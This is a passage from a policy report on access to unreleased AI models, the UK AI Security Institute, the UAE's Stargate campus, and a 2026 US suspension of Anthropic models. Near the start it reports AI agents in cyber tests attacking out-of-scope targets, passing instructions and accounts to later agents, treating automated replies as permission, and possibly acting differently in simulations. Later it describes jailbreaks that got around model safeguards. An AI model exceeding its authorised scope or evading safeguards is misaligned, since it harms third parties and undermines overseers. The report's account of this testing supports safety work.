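Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The gap is a poor measure of how the two models compare, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The institute's own errors contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. The institute had no monitoring that could block such behaviour during a run. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, according to OpenAI (2026). By comparison, OpenAI told Australia about the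 Medicare breach 29 days after recording it.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, after adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Another country wanting equally deep access would need comparable security. A new institute with a small budget might get the models before it could test them safely.

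The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in a simulation of the internet, again with the classifiers off. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did it occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope.

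OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is more favourable. It says Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The two organisations ran different tests, so both results could be correct. A more capable model may also complete more attacks because it is better at them, even if it is no more willing to try. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, although it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. The main uncertainty is whether Astra behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

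Despite these doubts, the government learned something it could not have learned from OpenAI's own summary. It may also share such findings with governments that lack the same access. In May 2026, Australia and Britain agreed to exchange information on AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026).

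### What developers changed after government tests

OpenAI says government testing has improved its safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's protections, including safeguards against biological misuse. In one detailed example, experts from the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining them with another attack, they got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI benefits from appearing cooperative, but it also had to admit that outsiders had found serious flaws in its product.

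The British institute's tests of unreleased models have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to an official report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the institute works with developers to fix flaws before systems are in wide use. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, an improvement of roughly 40 times. They still found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute can claim only part of the credit for the improvement, because developers have their own security teams and their own reasons to make models harder to misuse.

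After the July incident, OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it assesses their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. This promise is easier to trace to the institute than most changes, but it concerns the testing rather than the models. The review could prevent another accident, but it could also lead OpenAI to refuse some of the deep access that makes the institute's tests useful.

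A delayed release would be stronger evidence of influence than these repairs and promises. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before the institute published its results. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it found, which gave OpenAI an argument for releasing the model. If the institute had thought the safeguards too weak, it could have told OpenAI or ministers, but it could not have stopped the release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute does not approve or ban models.

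The institute does not publish everything it finds about each model either. By January 2026 it had published detailed tests of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had given anonymous results for at least 22 others, judging by the total in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It has named more models since. Naming a model puts more pressure on its developer to respond, but an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

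### How the White House interrupted the access

In September 2026, the institute's good relations with developers were not enough to get it access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only a group of American organisations had the model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers.

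Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. When asked to justify the policy, the official began, "Because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

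The institute's testers were as skilled as in August, so a loss of expertise cannot explain the change. The extent of the interruption is less clear. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The White House reversed its request 17 days after Politico's report. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, while Narayan said a summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together. Both explanations are diplomatic, and neither involves British data centres. Britain's alliance with the United States probably helped, since Narayan described a long-standing relationship built on trust, but it had not prevented the original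 request.

More compute might have given Anthropic or OpenAI a reason to lobby for Britain, as Egan expects developers to do for Australia. But the White House gave a security reason for its request, and even Leicht expects compute to help only a little in such cases. The power ministers sought in October would not have removed the problem either, because if Britain had ordered a test while Washington was asking for a delay, the developer would have had to choose between a customer's government and its own.

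Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also planned to argue that Britain should develop more technology itself to have a greater say, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. It could set standards for private testing firms and develop ways to verify what other countries are doing with AI, neither of which would require Washington to release a new model early.

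### British data centres and the OpenAI memorandum

The timing makes it unlikely that data centres secured the institute's access. Developers promised early access in June 2023, while the £45 billion of investment in British data centres dates from July 2024 onwards. Anthropic was apparently building no data centres of its own in Britain when it let the institute test Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

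When the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, it was still looking for ways to strengthen the country's ability to train advanced models. It also needed to win over local communities. Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, reported in October that ministers might require data centres to invest locally to make the centres more appealing. As in Australia, such local benefits could compete with safety terms.

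The OpenAI memorandum covers both infrastructure and safety, so it is the most likely place to find one being traded for the other, but it deals with them in separate sections.

| Section | What OpenAI and the government intend | What this may include |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Infrastructure | Look for ways to deliver Britain's plans for AI infrastructure | OpenAI joining AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres, and work on training, testing and running models |
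| 4. Technical information exchange | Improve understanding of AI capabilities and security risks, and reduce those risks | A new information-sharing programme with the institute, joint safety research and better safeguards |

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) does not make its infrastructure and safety sections depend on each other. Nothing in the text releases OpenAI from sharing information if it never builds in a Growth Zone, or denies it a site if it stops sharing. Like Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, it is not legally binding. The safety section refers to "expanding the existing partnership" with the institute, which shows that OpenAI was cooperating on safety before it signed the infrastructure terms.

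There could still be an informal link. The same department runs the institute and handles OpenAI's infrastructure plans, so the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The memorandum also discusses using OpenAI's models in public services, which could make it harder for Britain to pressure the company later. If courts or government departments came to rely on the models, ministers would be less willing to risk a dispute over a missing safety report. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* criticises the agreement for embedding American companies in public institutions.

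### Why hosting staff is easier than hosting a developer

Britain has offices of frontier AI developers, which most countries trying to attract data centres lack. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. OpenAI chose the city for its first office abroad, where research and engineering teams help develop frontier models, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Officials can consult specialists at these offices nearby, and the institute can try to recruit them.

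It is hard to tell how much this helped the institute gain access. Sunak discussed AI regulation with DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, at the same London event where he announced the developers' promises. But Anthropic and OpenAI made the promise too, and OpenAI had at most recently planned its London office. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, when announcing the restored access in October 2026. Google's presence in London may have made that test easier to arrange, but the White House had just withdrawn its request, which is a simpler explanation.

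Persuading a whole frontier developer to move would be far harder. After the Pentagon threatened in early 2026 to bar Anthropic from defence contracts, some Europeans suggested that the company could move to Europe. Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a frontier developer is mostly an enormous amount of compute with a thin layer of organisation around it, and that these Europeans were treating Anthropic as a group of engineers who might prefer another city.

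Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into use at one American project. All the public AI supercomputers in the EU's EuroHPC programme together had about 57,000 AI chips, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ in power. New European sites would also open years later, so a developer that moved and waited for them could fall behind its rivals.

A developer that moved abroad could not count on using its American data centres in the meantime. Leicht expects that the US government could use export controls to block a newly foreign company from using chips in the United States, even over the internet. The company would also lose easy access to American investors just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that opens one data centre abroad can keep its American compute, investors and legal home, so a government can realistically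 compete for a data centre but has almost no chance of becoming a developer's home state.

Leicht recommends that allied countries aim for a sizeable minority of developers' compute and business activity. He warns that a developer could have a large presence abroad and still keep its most important work in the United States. This applies to offices as well as data centres. Researchers in London may help build a model whose weights and training compute are in America. If relations with Britain deteriorate, the company can offer them jobs in America, and the British government cannot keep a research team in the country as it might keep a building. The offices' most lasting benefit to the institute may be that some of their researchers leave to work for the government.

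## The United Arab Emirates: a large host under American conditions

Britain gained access to unreleased models while it had little frontier compute. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is close to the reverse case, since it is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. American companies will operate the first part of the site. If hosting on this scale automatically gave a government a say over AI safety, the UAE should be among the first to have one.

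### The May 2025 agreement

The American and Emirati governments announced the plan in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. It centres on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

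Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes the reported terms of the UAE's agreement with the United States. The UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. For every facility G42 built at home, it would have to build an equivalent one in the United States. The American commerce secretary said the agreement had strong guarantees against the diversion of chips, but the details were not public when Egan wrote.

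The agreement followed a smaller, similar deal. After G42 agreed to give up its Chinese partnerships and technology, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and the American government approved chips for a site that Microsoft would run. Egan notes that the Chinese investments reportedly went to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoun controlled.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the network security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. This arrangement limits what the UAE can learn, because the two American operators will own the records of who uses the chips unless the contracts provide otherwise.

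According to Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*, OpenAI said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. That describes inference, whereas Egan's argument for Australia depends on training.

### How much was running by December 2026

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. G42 told Reuters in September that work on the campus was going as planned, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as almost finished. But by 4 December nobody had publicly confirmed that it was running. In October 2025, G42 had expected the full gigawatt to take three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). The whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its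 biggest test yet*, 2026).

In 2025 Leicht thought the UAE might have chips equal to about two million H100s through 2026, and perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's compute. He called this the best case and said it depended on the chips arriving and going into service quickly.

The chips did not arrive that quickly. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Epoch AI's figures for January 2026 imply up to 1.5 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, so the 200-megawatt first phase would hold at most about 300,000. That is 2% of the 15 million in the world at the time. If the world total then tripled within a year, as Egan says it does, that share would fall below 1%.

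This leaves out the UAE's other data centres, but they are too small to close the gap. The Middle East has about one gigawatt of data centres of every kind, according to figures from the property company JLL in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Even if all of it were in the UAE and used for AI, it would equal only 3.4% of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025.

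Leicht's range is more plausible as a forecast for 2030. If the UAE finished all five gigawatts by then, and the world had the 100 gigawatts that Walker assumed, the UAE would have 5% of the total, barely enough to make it what Leicht called an AI oil state.

### Who sets the conditions

Most of the conditions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls. In 2025 it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, about a third of what the reported deal would have given the company each year. A July 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) placed the UAE on a list of America's closest export-control partners. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* explains that the rule still requires a licence for advanced AI chips, with exceptions for Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud division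 Core42, and certain American companies. The eight exempt American companies include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

The exception for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. To keep it, the two companies must become American companies or obtain renewed approval. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a clause that sets the deadline for becoming American companies as 10 April.

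Nobody outside the US government seems to know what becoming an American company would involve for G42. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake, or putting the most sensitive parts of G42 under a separate American-controlled board. Export-control specialists had never seen such a clause, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). The Trump administration may want a way out if chips reach China, something to trade in later negotiations, or a share in the company. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American firm, but would not comment on the clause.

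Selling G42 to American owners would damage one of its main products, "sovereign AI", which lets other governments run their work on G42's machines and keep legal control of it. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored, so an American G42 could no longer promise that control. The UAE would also lose ownership of the company that leads the campus, though it would still control the land and power.

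On 16 November 2026, BIS added a rule for data centres worldwide. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026). American suppliers therefore have a strong reason to demand customer information from Emirati operators, the kind of information that Malaysia's government lacked about its own industry.

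| What one side supplies | Main condition | How it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for G42 and Core42 | The companies become American or obtain renewed approval | The exception expires in April 2027 |
| Chips for American operators in the UAE | The operators stay on BIS's approved list | BIS changes the list, or an operator orders fewer chips |
| Chips for any data centre abroad | No large-scale computing for Chinese-headquartered companies without a licence | BIS refuses a licence for further shipments |
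| Models and cloud services | Contracts with American companies | A company or the US government suspends the service |
| Emirati investment in the United States | The UAE keeps its access to chips | The UAE holds back money it has not yet spent |
| Land and power in the UAE | Emirati approval | The UAE refuses new sites or restricts existing ones |

The United States has the stronger position once both sides have delivered. It can stop the next shipment of chips and let those already delivered become obsolete. The UAE cannot easily recover money it has spent on American data centres. The Emirati company Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, so the United States now also hosts Core42.

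The UAE could seize American chips on its territory, but Leicht calls this strategic suicide in normal times. He thinks the threat might matter in a severe crisis between the United States and China, when a host could offer its chips to the other side.

The UAE has some leverage of its own, mostly from money and its military relationship with the United States. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own parts of G42 and have influence in Washington. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American military bases in the country have become more important since the war with Iran began. EnterpriseAM expects these interests to help maintain the supply of chips, but the interests have little to do with how developers test their models.

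Saudi Arabia's experience also suggests that compute was not the main reason for the UAE's good terms. In 2025 the United States approved the same number of chips for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, but Saudi Arabia has not since received the special status given to the UAE. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* reports that BIS attributed this status to the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, including its support during the Iran war, and its commitment to stop the diversion of American technology. BIS also has an officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities against smuggling.

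Some Democrats in Congress suspect another reason for the chip approvals. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal, and the lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the approvals.

### What the Emirates asked for, and what is missing

The UAE sought chips, investment and a place in the American AI industry, and has received some of each. It has also arranged to use American AI models. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI, G42 and the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership to apply OpenAI's technology to oil production and trading, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models.

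No documented term gives the UAE a role in safety testing, or access to incident reports or information about developers' internal models. No developer is known to have delayed a release or added a safeguard at the UAE's request. The two governments have not published the whole agreement, so it may contain something on safety, but neither side has publicly said that it does. The known security terms protect chips and technology from China and would not give either government information about how a model behaves.

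Investment has not visibly brought access to safety information either. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. But EnterpriseAM reported that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, no Gulf investor held the 5% stake that would have required disclosure.

The UAE may have wanted a say on safety and failed to get it, or it may never have asked. The public evidence fits the second explanation better, since there is no report of a request or a refusal. Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly believes that AI will replace human labour, so he does not seem to doubt how powerful it could become. But he is both the security official who might ask for safety terms and the head of the company that sells the compute. Strict terms could drive customers away from G42 or delay its chips.

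The UAE could probably obtain some safety terms if it tried. Its hereditary rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority, as Egan points out, so they could quickly require data-centre operators to report incidents. American companies might accept a narrow duty to report attacks on Emirati systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic said they would in Australia.

Tests of unreleased models would be much harder to get. The White House tried to delay them even for Britain, and it has more reason to worry about Chinese access through the UAE. The UAE would also be asking at a bad time, because G42's exception is about to expire.

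The UAE's experience is therefore evidence against the idea that hosting automatically brings safety access. It is weaker evidence about Egan's proposal, in which Australia would ask for that access in advance.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes also interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Banking and business software failed across the region, the Asia Society reports. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones.

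Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck the Bahrain site because the site provided intelligence to the American military. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has itself been attacked. So the American military presence that helps the UAE bargain for chips also makes its data centres more likely targets.

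By September the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Six people familiar with the plans described the changes to Reuters, and four of them said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, defenses to intercept drones and missiles, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase would continue near the air base with some added protection.

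These risks weaken the UAE's bargaining position with developers. The UAE came first in the Carnegie researchers' financial comparison of ten countries, but a developer that needs a stronger building and a backup site gains less by going there. If the UAE then made demanding safety requests, the developer would lose less by choosing Texas. Smaller sites would also be easier to abandon one at a time and less suitable for training. American data centres are vulnerable too, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports, but they are much further from Iran's drones.

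The UAE will also depend more on the United States if it needs American help to defend the sites. But Brookings warns that large training clusters abroad could draw the United States into new commitments to protect them. Valuable American equipment in Abu Dhabi would give the US government another reason to defend against Iranian missiles. The UAE might therefore gain some military protection from hosting even if it learned nothing about the models.

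Emirati officials are also considering "digital embassies", data centres on foreign soil that would run a country's essential services under its own laws if its sites at home failed. Estonia already has one in Luxembourg, whose officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that such an arrangement was a big request to make of a host, which would have to accept sensitive work it could not see. A developer could ask for the same protection in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would find it awkward to refuse if it wanted that protection from other countries.

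### The American debate over training abroad

Some American analysts want more frontier compute in the Gulf because waits for grid connections and local opposition are slowing data centre construction in the United States, where some states are considering bans on new centres. The UAE has money, cheap energy and a government that can approve projects quickly. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a possible "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology.

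They also want to keep the UAE away from China. If the United States refused to sell chips, the Emirates might buy Chinese ones once China had enough good chips to export. Egan therefore recommended in 2025 that the United States keep working with the UAE, with strong security and checks on customers. She also saw a chance for the two countries to build data centres together in poorer countries, as Microsoft and G42 planned to do in Kenya.

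But Egan would limit what the UAE could host. Like Merchant, she thought the possible dangers of frontier training called for a trusted host. She named Australia and Britain as the only partners the United States should rely on for frontier training. Other countries would get compute below the frontier, and the United States would make sure the UAE did not overtake it. Under this policy, the UAE could become a very large host and still have no frontier training run to bargain over.

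Brookings has raised further objections in the first paper of a series funded by Google's philanthropic arm. Spies could steal model weights or sabotage a site, and a host country's laws might let it demand data or change how a company operates. The United States might also come to depend on foreign sites that would be slow and expensive to replace. Brookings wants to establish which kinds of work could safely go to which countries, and on what terms. It does not conclude that the United States should keep all frontier compute at home.

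Brookings warns that hosts may acquire "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in diplomatic disputes. This is almost exactly what Egan hopes Australia will gain. If American officials share Brookings's concern, they will try to limit any host's leverage over developers before the host can use it. They could require a developer to keep a backup site in the United States, or forbid it to train its most important models abroad. A close ally might persuade them to relax such limits, but probably only by convincing them that it would never use its leverage against the United States.

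## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models: control by the home government

The US government uses export controls to decide how many advanced chips reach the UAE. In June 2026 it also used export-control law against AI models. Anthropic responded by switching off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide, including those in countries with many American data centres. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to selected partners for cybersecurity work.

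### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government told it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

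| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House issues an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers and the government to cooperate on new frontier models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both |
| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
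| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic later said the government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed the safeguards by asking the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon reported this despite the close financial ties with Anthropic that had worried Heim and colleagues. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders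 had little other evidence to compare with its account. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the government's legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, although Britain had more reason than most countries to expect special treatment. Its AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

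### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could now supply the model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick ended the requirement for both models.

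He did so after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for security risks and address them, according to the German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic also promised to give the government access to models and safeguards before release, share information on jailbreaks and misuse, and put resources into joint safety research. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, the issue on which it and the government had disagreed.

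Anthropic also changed the product by training a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At first the classifier also blocked some routine coding and debugging requests.

Several of these promises resemble the safety terms that Egan wants for Australia. The American government obtained them in 18 days, and in return it only had to lift its own order. It could also send another letter if Anthropic broke them, which gives the promises more force than a memorandum of understanding.

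The gain in safety is harder to judge. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and if Anthropic is right about the less capable models, an attacker could have used one of those instead. Defenders also lost access to the two models, as critics complained in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No order is known to have required this. Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Australia, Britain and the UAE are not known to have obtained a similar delay.

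The American government had no settled procedure for this. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks a trusted way to assess the security risks of frontier models, so it falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure.

### How using a model became an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

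Neither fit easily. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, while the model's weights stay on the server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, and Mayer Brown notes that this implies BIS did not already have that power.

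The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts Commerce will respond that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay argues that this response is unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules do not treat sharing that version as a deemed export.

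The customer that sued on 23 June argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The customer had employees in Canada, but the rule was about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Mayer Brown still described the case as open. The weakness of the order's legal basis did not help foreign users, because Anthropic complied at once.

For a host country, the most important part of the order is its coverage of transfers within a single foreign country. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter that ended the requirement, which had covered "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". On its face, the order therefore applied even to a model running on a server in Sydney for a customer in Sydney.

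### What stayed available abroad

Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 is known to have stayed available from a data centre in any country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still working to restore it on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies have data centres in many countries, but if any of them had been running the models locally, that did not protect local customers.

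A host country could in theory have ordered a data centre on its territory to keep serving Fable 5, but no government is known to have tried. The operator would have faced conflicting orders from two governments, and it would have needed a working copy that Anthropic could not disable. Even if the host had succeeded, it would have had a model that received no updates and a dispute with the US government over a security order.

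The better option for foreign customers was to switch to another model. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so they could fall back on Opus 4.8 or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A country with its own chips could therefore keep running a fairly capable model during a suspension. This is a benefit of having compute at home, but it gives the government no influence over Anthropic.

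Allied governments responded mostly with statements. France's president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thought the alarm misplaced. He argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a justified or an excessive response to a security problem, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. Allies still had reason to worry, because Commerce at first made no exception for friendly countries.

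Hosts did not get the models back early either. Fable 5 returned everywhere on the same day, however many data centres a country had.

### American operators on foreign soil

The US government could also act through American companies that run data centres abroad. Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over activity on its territory and over its nationals elsewhere, including companies. If Microsoft operates a data centre in Frankfurt, Germany can claim jurisdiction because the data centre is on its territory, and the United States can do so because Microsoft is American.

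Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often the United States could make such a claim. In 2024 they searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They first asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about each country, then checked the results by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, some only planned. For each project they tried to identify the operator, the company that ran the site or provided cloud services there, which was not necessarily the owner. Most projects did not disclose their computing power, so the researchers used the money invested, $360 billion in all, as a rough substitute.

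| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value. Richardson and colleagues combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

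0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. The same method gives 80% for AI data centres. The estimate is very uncertain because the operators of some sites are unknown. If American companies ran all of those sites, the 76% would rise to about 93%. But the data probably miss many Chinese data centres, and counting them would lower the American share. The search also ended before the United States and the UAE announced their campus.

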